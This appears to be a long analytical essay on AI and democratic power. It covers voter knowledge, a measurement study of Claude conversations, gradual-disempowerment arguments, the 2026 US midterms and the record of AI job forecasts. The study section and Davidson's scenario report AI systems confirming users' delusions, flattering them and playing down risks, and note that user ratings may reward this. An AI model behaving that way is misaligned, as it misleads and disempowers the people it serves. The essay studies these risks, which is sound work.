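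In Bonomi's model, two candidates compete for votes and choose how much effort to put into designing good policies. The better voters can tell a good policy from a bad one, the more effort the candidates make. But employers pay for knowledge only if it helps production. No company gains enough from better government to train its staff to judge policy, so the economy can produce workers who are too specialised to judge it well.

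His main result about AI is that its effect on democracy depends on which jobs it takes. If AI takes over specialists' narrow tasks, more people end up in coordinating jobs, and voters on average understand complicated policies better. If it takes over coordination, more people end up in narrow jobs, and voters understand less.

Suppose a port has 80 specialists who each understand 20% of a complicated plan and 20 coordinators who each understand 80%. On average, they understand 32% of it. Software that did the work of ten specialists would raise the average among the remaining staff to 33%. Software that did the work of eleven coordinators would lower it to 26%. The port would choose the second program because it saves one more salary. Bonomi proves that when the difference in savings is small enough, the choice that is better for the company is worse for society.

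Bonomi's model assumes that everyone who loses a job finds another, so it shows how AI could weaken democracy even with full employment. There is less evidence that real voters behave as they do in the model. Bonomi reports that Dutch workers answer questions about family policy more accurately when the questions match what they know from work, and that European workers with supervisory or strategic duties know more about inflation. He notes that neither finding establishes causation. Voters also learn from school and the news, and many follow a party they trust.

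It is also unclear which jobs AI will take. Myerson expects it to replace regional managers, who are coordinators. The American payroll records instead show fewer beginners in jobs exposed to AI, and beginners usually have narrow tasks. Most coordinators started as beginners, so there could be a shortage of coordinators in twenty years, even if losing beginners seems less harmful to democracy at first.

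Bonomi considers giving better-informed people more say in elections. This would improve policies, but politicians would also direct more public money to those people, which could leave society worse off. He prefers educating people about more than their own jobs.

### How often do people hand their judgment to Claude?

People also hand decisions to AI in private life. Sharma and colleagues made the first large attempt to measure how often this might harm them, using 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025.

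One version of Claude filtered out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger version read the rest and rated the risks of false beliefs, borrowed value judgments and out-of-character actions as none, mild, moderate or severe. Confirming a user's delusion about a government plot, for example, counted as severe.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
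|---|---|
| Severe risk of false beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that a user was severely vulnerable | About 0.3% |
| Any moderate or severe risk, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Any moderate or severe risk, in conversations about software development | Under 1% |

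These rates are low, but on a service with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would carry a severe risk of false beliefs. Some users immediately regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, and one summary of such cases includes the phrase "it wasn't me".

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. They also did so when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but not when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. Companies that train AI on such ratings could end up rewarding it for misleading people. In a separate test, the system that Anthropic uses to score answers during training neither encouraged nor discouraged this behaviour much.

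The risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. The people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their problems.

The study is also limited to one company's assistant, and it examines each conversation separately, so it misses users who regretted something but never came back to say so. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's in more than 95% of test cases, which is not very precise on a four-level scale.

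None of this measures a loss of collective control. A woman who lets Claude write all her messages can still vote and take her landlord to court. The residents of the imaginary city could all write their own messages and think clearly, yet still be unable to change the rulebook. Losing a skill also isn't always a loss of control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS.

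Private dependence on AI could still contribute to a collective loss of control. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both the study and *Gradual Disempowerment*. They and their colleagues suggest that people who leave their judgment to AI might outcompete people who don't, so that a growing share of important work would no longer reflect anyone's values. Elections could also suffer. When voters make different mistakes, some cancel out, but if millions of people asked the same assistant about the same policy, they might all make the same mistake. The study provides no evidence that either has happened.

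### Would people fight back?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out the public's reaction. Jedlička says they include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers, although disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance.

People also react to what they expect. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, workers who expect AI to take their jobs might strike or change how they vote years before it could. If such reactions became strong enough to redirect AI development, a point Jedlička calls the "social singularity," predicting disempowerment could help prevent it.

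He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party has tighter control over companies. Both might slow or change the spread of AI.

This is a fair criticism of any account in which society becomes steadily more helpless, but resistance doesn't always succeed. Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI by striking in 2023, when studios couldn't make their programmes without them. The Luddites, whom Jedlička also mentions, broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the British government sent soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to have AI-enhanced security forces that could hold off a revolution.

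Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. He also expects people whose jobs depend on AI companies to defend those companies. His argument gives a good reason to expect conflict, but much less reason to expect the public to win. The public's chances are probably best while employers and governments still need people.

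### Would loyal AI advisers protect people?

Davidson's main objection is that people would have AI to help them. If developers learn to make AI truthful and loyal, presidents and company heads could ask it whether they were about to lose control. It would tell them, and they would have strong reason to act. Only a few dozen people would need to agree on what to do. Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

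He also argues that handing decisions to AI could increase people's control, as hiring a good lawyer does. He thinks refusing to hand over control to trustworthy AI might be a grave mistake. Axios attributed a similar view to some Anthropic employees in November 2026.

Davidson recognises that his argument is more reassuring for presidents than for everyone else. In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit thinks that giving every citizen a loyal AI adviser would help, but not enough, because companies and governments would have advisers too, and could afford better ones. Today someone who sues a large company has a chance of outsmarting it, because the company also relies on human thinking. A cheap AI model would probably lose to the most expensive one. A company's AI systems could also work together easily, whereas millions of personal advisers would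 be working for people who want different things.

Loyal advisers might be better at cooperating than Kulveit allows. In the imaginary city, they could discover that 5,000 claimants had lost their benefits for the same bad reason and help them bring one lawsuit. But the lawsuit would work only if a court could still make the city pay. Kulveit similarly concludes that people need both AI of their own and a state committed to empowering them.

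Someone more powerful than the user might also manipulate them through an adviser that seems loyal, as the philosopher Matthieu Queloz has warned. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that his design for such advisers would rule out outside interference if companies followed it. Companies would still have to be made to follow it.

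### Would people notice in time?

A coup might be over before anyone could respond, but gradual disempowerment would take longer. Davidson argues that people would understand the problem much better once it had begun, and could use AI to help solve it. He therefore thinks much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

Australia's "robodebt" scheme offers some support for this. From 2015 the government used an automated system to accuse hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients of owing money. Claimants, lawyers and journalists objected for years, and in November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt of this kind was unlawful. It later repaid the money. But the system's central mistake was easy to explain. It spread people's annual income evenly over the year, even if their earnings had varied from month to month. Outsiders would have had far more trouble finding a mistake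 in thousands of pages of rules that only software could apply.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice small losses of control until they had already given up their authority, and that researchers still have no formal definition for measuring these losses. In the Claude study, most users who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret, which is another reason to doubt that people would notice.

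Davidson also made the strongest case he could against his own view, and found it more plausible than he had expected. In his scenario, companies gain an advantage by using AI that doesn't seek power but doesn't fully serve people either. Their customers come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the risks, and adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing. More careful people use less AI, so they own a shrinking share of the economy.

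Even people who notice a problem may not fix it. Scientists and governments understood the danger of climate change by the early 1990s, but emissions kept rising for decades because each country gained from burning fossil fuels while all countries shared the harm.

Some precautions would be cheap, though. The imaginary city could have its caseworkers decide 200 randomly chosen claims a month without seeing the AI system's answers. At an hour and a half per claim, this would take two people. The council would learn how often the system and the caseworkers disagreed, and it would still employ people who could judge a claim. If the rules became too complicated for those two people to apply, the council would find out within a month.

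## Can voters still change the course of AI?

Noticing a loss of control in time helps only if people can still act on it, and in a democracy the obvious way to act is to vote. The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first large test of how voters would respond to AI. Americans elected the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and most state governors. Democrats took control of Congress. In 40 of 41 local contests, voters chose to limit data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI.

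### What voters thought of AI

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it, according to NDTV Profit. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. These add up to 56%, but the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* gives that figure for AI and data centres together.

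Other polling seems to contradict this. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, says AI was "literally the bottom option", at 1% of what drove people's votes. Both results can be right, because a voter can call five issues major factors but has only one main reason for voting. AI probably worried most voters but decided very few votes. In early figures from NBC's poll, reported in Gândul's *Primele exit-poll-uri de la alegerile din Statele Unite*, 39% named the economy as the country's most important problem and 32% named the state of democracy. The six answers listed add up to 100% and don't include AI, so anyone who cared most about AI had to pick something else.

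Public opinion has quickly turned against data centres. A Heatmap poll in September 2025 found the public evenly split on them, according to Brookings' *why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*. Fourteen months later, 76% of voters told NBC they would oppose a new one in their community. The polls may have worded the question differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large change. Many people also worry about AI itself. In another NBC poll, covered in September by KYMA's *NBC News poll reveals Americans' feelings toward AI and data centers* (2026), 70% of more than 7,000 adults were more worried than excited about it.

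### How much of the swing was about AI?

Democrats would probably have done well in the midterms even if AI had not been an issue. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. CBS News called the election a referendum on Trump, and most voters in its exit poll said his tariffs had hurt the economy.

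The best evidence that AI added to the swing is an August survey of 1,000 adults, which the researchers describe in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Among people who opposed a data centre in their community, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favour Democrats after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographic differences. But this is only a correlation. Someone who turned against Trump over petrol prices might also have turned against the data centres he was promoting.

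Most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby, but most of those who did still voted Republican, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*. The issue rarely outweighed party loyalty, at least for these voters.

### Why both AI lobbies could claim success

Two rival networks of super PACs spent heavily on candidates. A super PAC is a fund that can spend unlimited money on elections as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate's campaign. NDTV Profit gave these figures while two races were still undecided:

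| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light national rules that override state laws | Stricter regulation of AI |
| Backers include | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Dario Amodei and other advocates of AI safety |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |

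Leading the Future's success rate is less impressive than it looks, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. A group that backed 40 certain winners and lost all eight close races it entered would still have a success rate of 83%. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, also backed many likely winners. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* (White, 2026), its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

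The AI networks mostly stayed out of close races in November. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most the industry spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024 (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

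Leading the Future won its best-known victory in a Democratic primary in New York City in June. It spent more than $8 million opposing Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, and he lost even though Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The result may frighten other legislators considering regulating AI. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain an obvious ally.

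Leading the Future also lost support because of the victory. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after many OpenAI employees objected, though such protests work only while a company needs its staff.

Public First could point to Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote major AI laws in Colorado and California and will now join the House. But Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either network lost. If voters had mainly been punishing opponents of regulation, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's. Party seems to have mattered more, though voters may also not have known which side a candidate's backers were on, since both networks' adverts largely avoided mentioning AI (Curi, 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*).

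Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee that he will do what his backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on adverts for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose.

Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, nearly four times as much as the two networks combined. His money supported Republicans generally and was not aimed at AI policy. He put $205 million into Texas, where his candidate for the Senate, Ken Paxton, lost. Paxton's loss is some reassurance for people who fear that the very rich can buy elections, but the losing side was unusually unpopular, and Democrats in the competitive Senate races outspent their opponents.

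Money may be more useful for stopping laws than for winning elections. A bill has to pass the House and the Senate and avoid a presidential veto, so its opponents need to block it only once. Lobbyists whose candidates lost in November could still get much of what they want if Congress does nothing.

### What towns can stop

The local votes are clearer evidence of what people think, because voters could judge a data centre without also judging Trump or the price of petrol. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said in a Newsweek discussion that Democratic and Republican areas voted in much the same way.

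*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists 27 measures limiting data centres that passed, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month pauses. Voters also defeated 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centres. Nine of these 40 measures only expressed an opinion and had no legal force. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) reports that voters favoured limits in 46 of the 47 contests held that year up to 13 November, with four more due in December.

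Even the binding measures are often narrow. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* explains that several apply only to large projects, typically those needing more than 25 megawatts, or last only 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval, and developers can look for another town. The restrictions may help companies that already own data centres, because less new competition would let them charge higher rents.

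Most opponents had concerns other than the future of human power. In the August survey, 28% of respondents mentioned environmental harm, 15% their quality of life and 10% higher utility bills, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. But voters told Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, that the world felt as if it was "spinning faster and less and less in their control", which is closer to a fear of disempowerment.

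Whatever their reasons, residents were using a form of power that does not depend on having a job. AI companies need land, water and electricity, and a town can refuse them permission to build even if all its residents are retired. People could therefore keep this power after they lose their economic importance. But it works only if courts and higher levels of government respect the town's decision, and a state that relied on taxes from AI would have a strong reason to overrule it.

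### Talk, laws and enforcement

Politicians are paying more attention to AI's effects on work, but still not much, and attention doesn't guarantee that they will pass laws or enforce them. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) examined 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments from January 2023 to April 2026. They used keywords to find speeches that might be about AI, then had a Google Gemini model classify them. The model agreed with a human coder 97.8% of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work.

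By Chueri and Törnberg's count, about six in every thousand speeches concerned AI and work in early 2026, up from about two in 2023. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55.2% were to promote AI or invest in it, 21.8% to regulate or restrict it, and 20.6% to train people. Only 2.3% were to compensate people, even though this category included unemployment benefits, shorter working hours and basic income.

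That is discouraging for anyone who expects governments to tax AI to replace lost wages, though the reason may only be that few people have lost their jobs to AI so far. The divisions between parties are more worrying. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view described AI as a threat to work. Radical-right parties mostly described it as an opportunity, despite their support among workers at risk from automation. Voting for these parties therefore does little to get those workers' problem discussed.

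In the United States, Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a bill to pause the building of AI data centres nationwide. Unlike with a local ban, developers could not avoid the pause by building in another town. But opponents can block most bills in the Senate unless 60 of its 100 members vote to proceed, and Trump strongly supports data centres.

A policy can also fail after a government adopts it. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, announced this year that the state would stop issuing permits for new data centres. The campaign group Public Citizen then found that Texas was still issuing some, and the state shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had called it a pause "in name only" and promised a moratorium. If an outside group had not checked the permits, voters might have believed the pause was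 working.

The main national commitments on AI safety are voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. This was to carry out an accord that companies signed with Trump in September, so the election did not produce it, though politicians may already have been worried about voters. Audits could reveal serious problems, but a company that missed the deadline would not be breaking the law, and none of these steps concerns wages or who owns AI. The government can force a company to act, as it did in June when it made Anthropic withdraw two models, but that order did not come from voters or Congress.

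### Acting while voters still have influence

The 2026 midterms can't show whether voters would keep their influence if machines did most of the work, because most working-age Americans still had jobs and their governments still needed their taxes. Drago and Laine argue that people have political power because rulers need them. Another theory is that this power comes from laws and long habit. Both predict that voters could still punish politicians in November, so the election gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

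The public backlash against data centres is moderately encouraging evidence that people can act before they lose influence. Opinion turned within about a year, well before AI had put large numbers of people out of work. This supports Jedlička's argument that people react to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. Politicians also reacted early. Abbott promised to stop the permits only a year after saying Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development".

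However, voters have mainly won limits on data centres. A country could keep them out of every town that objects and still let a few owners take most of the income from AI. Voters may not have much time to win more. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers of Congress, so a bill that Trump opposes would probably have to wait for a new president in January 2029. Amodei expects AI to displace half of entry-level office jobs no later than 2030.

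Some Democrats in the new Congress say they will move quickly. Greg Casar, who chairs the House's progressive caucus, wants to make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority, and Senator Ed Markey has promised many subpoenas. Subpoenas don't need Trump's signature and could reveal information that companies want to keep private. But they would draw attention to AI without changing the law, and Congress has often questioned technology executives without legislating afterwards.

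A binding law that the largest AI companies had tried to stop would be better evidence of voters' power. Nick Penniman, who founded the political reform group Issue One, wants product-liability rules and a federal agency that evaluates AI systems before release. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, wants a cabinet-level agency and a ban on superintelligence. An agency would need enough money and expertise to inspect the systems, and the willingness to delay a profitable product. Congress could create an agency with none of these and still tell voters it had regulated AI.

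Laws about jobs would be harder to enforce. Mamo suggests rules for layoffs caused by AI but admits that it is hard to tell when automation is responsible. A law that gave every citizen a share of AI companies' profits would be easier to check, because people could see whether the money arrived. It would also do more than a safety test to preserve their economic agency.

State legislatures may act sooner than Congress. Democrats will control at least 50 of the 99 state chambers, their first majority since before the 2010 elections, and state laws don't need 60 Senate votes or Trump's approval. But Leading the Future wants Congress to override such laws with a single set of national rules. If Congress replaced them with weak rules when most voters wanted stronger ones, that would suggest voters had less influence over AI than the midterm results implied.

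## How reliable are the people making the predictions?

Voters who act before most jobs have gone are trusting a forecast. Scientists and economists have predicted mass technological unemployment several times since the 1960s, and it hasn't happened. But experts have repeatedly underestimated what AI would be able to do, so people who dismiss the warnings don't have a good record either.

### Earlier warnings about work

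In March 1964 a group of scientists, economists and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution" (Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, 1964). They argued that computers and automatic machines could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour. They thought the link between jobs and incomes was breaking, and wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income. They set no deadline for their predictions. US unemployment fell from about 5% in 1964 to 3.5% by 1969.

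Wassily Leontief, who had won a Nobel Prize in economics, predicted in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983) that people's role in production would shrink, as the role of farm horses had before tractors replaced them all. He gave no date. Since then, the number of Americans with jobs has grown from about 100 million to about 160 million. His prediction about income has been more accurate. Labour's share of what American businesses produce is the lowest on record, though it is still more than half.

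In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. This is the most quoted number in the debate. To produce it, they and a group of machine-learning specialists judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model on those judgments and applied it to 702 occupations.

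Frey and Osborne estimated what share of jobs computers could technically do. They didn't try to predict how many jobs employers would automate or what new work would appear. Many people still read their 47% figure as a forecast that nearly half of workers would lose their jobs. US unemployment fell from over 7% in 2013 to under 4% ten years later, which refutes that forecast but not their estimate. Kapanadze (2026), in *Robotize this*, also calls the 47% a misunderstood estimate, but wrongly describes it as a share of tasks rather than jobs. OECD researchers later examined what individual workers do, since people with the same job title often do different things, and estimated that only about 9% of jobs in 21 countries were at high risk of automation.

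Hinton's best-known mistake came in 2016, when he told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought AI would obviously read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Both deadlines have passed. AI can now match specialists on many kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

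Hinton predicted what AI would be able to do much more accurately than what hospitals would do with it. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for diagnoses. If AI makes scans quicker to read, doctors may also order more of them.

### Why old failures are weak evidence

Kapanadze thinks history should reassure us. He cites the move from farms to factories and offices, and the shipping container, which cut the cost of loading a tonne of cargo from $5.86 to 16 cents. Dockworkers' jobs almost disappeared, but world trade grew enormously.

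People may always find new work, or they may find it only until machines can do the new work too. Both theories predict that employment would recover after the tractor and the shipping container, so someone who gives the second theory a 30% chance has no reason to change that estimate because of the recoveries.

A reassuring record can last for decades and then end, as it did for horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States kept growing for decades after railways arrived, partly because the animals were needed to haul goods to and from stations. It peaked at about 26 million around 1915. By 1960, when trucks and tractors could do that work too, it had fallen to about 3 million.

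The old failures do count against the pessimists in another way, because some of the forecasters who were wrong also said that this time was different. Leontief wrote in 1982 that past experience was no longer a reliable guide because computers were taking on "increasingly complex mental tasks" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss*, 2016). He may have been right about what would eventually make people hard to employ, but he expected it much too soon. His mistake is a good reason to distrust anyone's dates, including Amodei's, but a much weaker reason to think that AI will never be able to do the new jobs.

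### Things AI was not supposed to do

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, gathered 169 forecasters. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their predictions with what happened. The table shows the probabilities they gave to results that AI later achieved.

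| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters greatly overestimated progress on green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not cautious about technology in general. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

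Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, made bolder predictions in May 2022. He named five things that AI would still be unable to do in 2029: follow a film, answer questions reliably about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of faultless code from a plain description, and turn published mathematical proofs into a form that computers can check. AI can already do the last of these, and it is good at answering questions about novels. The prediction about cooking still looks likely to hold. In *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH* (2026), Liron Shapira, who hosts a programme about the danger of AI, promised to "demolish" Marcus's predictions, but that is premature because there are three years to go.

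The forecasters have done worst at predicting progress in mathematics. In 2025 the institute asked more than 300 experts how likely it was that, by 2030, AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 20%. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* describes how a group of AI agents found a case in which the equations break down. Scientific American reports that this solves the problem as written, though many experts had imagined a harder version. The forecast isn't officially settled yet, because the prize rules require a two-year wait after publication.

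One superforecaster, Dan Mayland, had given a much better answer, putting the chance at 40%. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that he chose this figure mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half away from a solution. Mayland had to decide whether this was a boast, since company heads have an interest in exaggerating but also know things that outsiders don't. The solution came about twenty months after Hassabis's statement, from a rival company.

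### Amodei's forecast so far

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Neither had happened by May 2026, the earliest date in his range, which runs to May 2030.

Unemployment has fallen slightly rather than risen since he spoke, from 4.2% to 4.0% in November 2026. That is below the 4.4% or so that a panel consulted by Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) forecast in mid-2026 for the end of the year. Even the most pessimistic quarter of the panel expected only about 4.7% by mid-2027. But three and a half years is long enough for a large change. US unemployment doubled from 5% to 10% in less than two years after December 2007.

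Losing half of entry-level jobs also probably wouldn't be enough to raise unemployment to the 10% in the forecast. In the payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, people aged 22 to 25 in the more exposed occupations held about 4% of all jobs. If half of those jobs disappeared and none of those workers found other work, unemployment would rise by about 2 points, to 6%. Some older people also have entry-level jobs, so the true figure could be higher. Reaching 10% would probably require AI to displace many experienced workers too, and their employment has held up so far.

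So far, Amodei's prediction about entry-level jobs has some support, but his prediction about unemployment has none. He said only that AI "could" cause these changes and gave no probability, so he could say in 2030 that low unemployment did not prove him wrong.

Amodei's other forecasts suggest that his dates tend to be too early. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He later said that this had happened at Anthropic but not everywhere. AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz still called the prediction "clearly wrong" in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. In that interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said AI had advanced roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two. That is an impressive record for a technology forecaster, though an error of a year or two is large for a prediction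 about the next six months.

### Who gains from alarm?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies get rules that suit them. If frightened politicians demanded expensive safety tests, for example, Anthropic could pay for them more easily than a start-up could. Alarming predictions may also attract investors, because software that could do half of all junior office jobs would be worth a fortune.

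There is some evidence for the charge. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026, and Mowshowitz noted in *AI #192* that its message to investors differed from its other rhetoric. He also reported in *AI #191* that a leaked bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress was similar to the FRONTIER Act but weaker. Its support for the weaker bill suggests that Anthropic may want milder rules than its warnings seem to call for. That support fits less well with a plan to burden smaller rivals with regulation, because stricter rules would do that better.

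Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concludes from years of reporting on companies that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Their employees at Anthropic have said things that would put off investors. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced in September 2026 that he was leaving because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone, put the chance above 10% within ten years, and said the company did not yet have a plan to solve the problem for superintelligence.

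Commercial interest is also a poor guide to what company heads predict. Altman needs investors as much as Amodei does, but he has called a jobs apocalypse unlikely. Alarm also hurts the companies, because worried voters have been blocking the data centres they need. Some of the gloomiest forecasters have little commercial interest in AI, such as Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about its dangers.

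Even if Amodei is sincere, he could still be wrong, as Hinton was about radiologists. A financial interest matters most when outsiders can't check a claim, such as how good an unreleased model is. It matters much less for a forecast of unemployment, because anyone can compare the forecast with the rate the government publishes every month.

Companies' lobbying is better evidence of their motives than their public statements. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. Bores has his own reasons to be angry with OpenAI, whose president helped fund the group that campaigned against him.

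### Investors, politicians and authors

Investors can profit from reassuring forecasts as easily as from alarming ones. Sacks is a venture capitalist. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed AI regulation in 2024 and expected only gradual progress, according to Shapira in *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*. The firm's founders have since helped fund the industry's campaign for light regulation. Casado may well have believed what he said, but his forecast suited his firm's interests as much as Amodei's suits Anthropic's.

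Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, started an investment fund after predicting very rapid progress. Its assets had fallen to $10 billion by the end of July 2026 after heavy losses, according to a Bloomberg report that Shapira lists. Putting money behind a forecast is good evidence that someone believes it. The fund's losses only weakly suggest that his forecast was wrong, because an investor can be right about a technology and still pay too much for the shares.

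Politicians tend to favour forecasts that support what they already want to do. Sanders introduced a bill for a 32-hour week in 2024. The next year, his staff asked GPT-4.1 how many jobs would disappear and recommended a 32-hour week as part of the response to those losses. The Trump administration wants American companies to build AI quickly, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the US can't pause because China won't. He is treating a forecast about Chinese policy as a fact.

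Authors and broadcasters need an audience. Harari sells books, and Patel's interview with Amodei carried an advertisement for Labelbox, which sells training material to AI developers. Shapira asked for donations during the broadcast in which he went through Marcus's predictions. These interests probably do more to encourage people to sound certain than to favour either side.

### What the speakers are experts in

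The prediction that AI will disempower most people depends on claims about computer science, business, economics and politics, and none of the people making it is an expert in all four. Hinton and Amodei know a great deal about what AI can do. Amodei also sees what his customers use it for, so he has some evidence about whether employers will adopt it. Neither man has any special knowledge of how wages adjust or why governments respect their citizens.

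Musk builds robots and runs factories, so he should know more than most people about automating physical work. But he is careless with dates. In December 2024 he said it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025. In August 2025, when somebody posted that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, he replied, "Your estimates are about right." Elsewhere he has said it would happen in "less than 20 years".

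Economists such as Restrepo and Brynjolfsson are better guides to jobs and income, and political scientists such as Ross are better guides to how rulers behave when they don't need taxes. Harari trained as a historian and knows more about institutions than about AI or bond markets. Hunter-Torricke spent his career in communications. Nobody is a real expert on whether people would ever recover lost power, because nobody has seen a comparable case.

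Understanding the technology isn't enough to settle the argument. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) compared experts' forecasts for the American economy and found that the experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. We also can't rely on whoever has been most accurate so far, because in the 2022 tournament people's scores on short-term questions had almost no relation to their views on long-term dangers.

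### What larger groups expect

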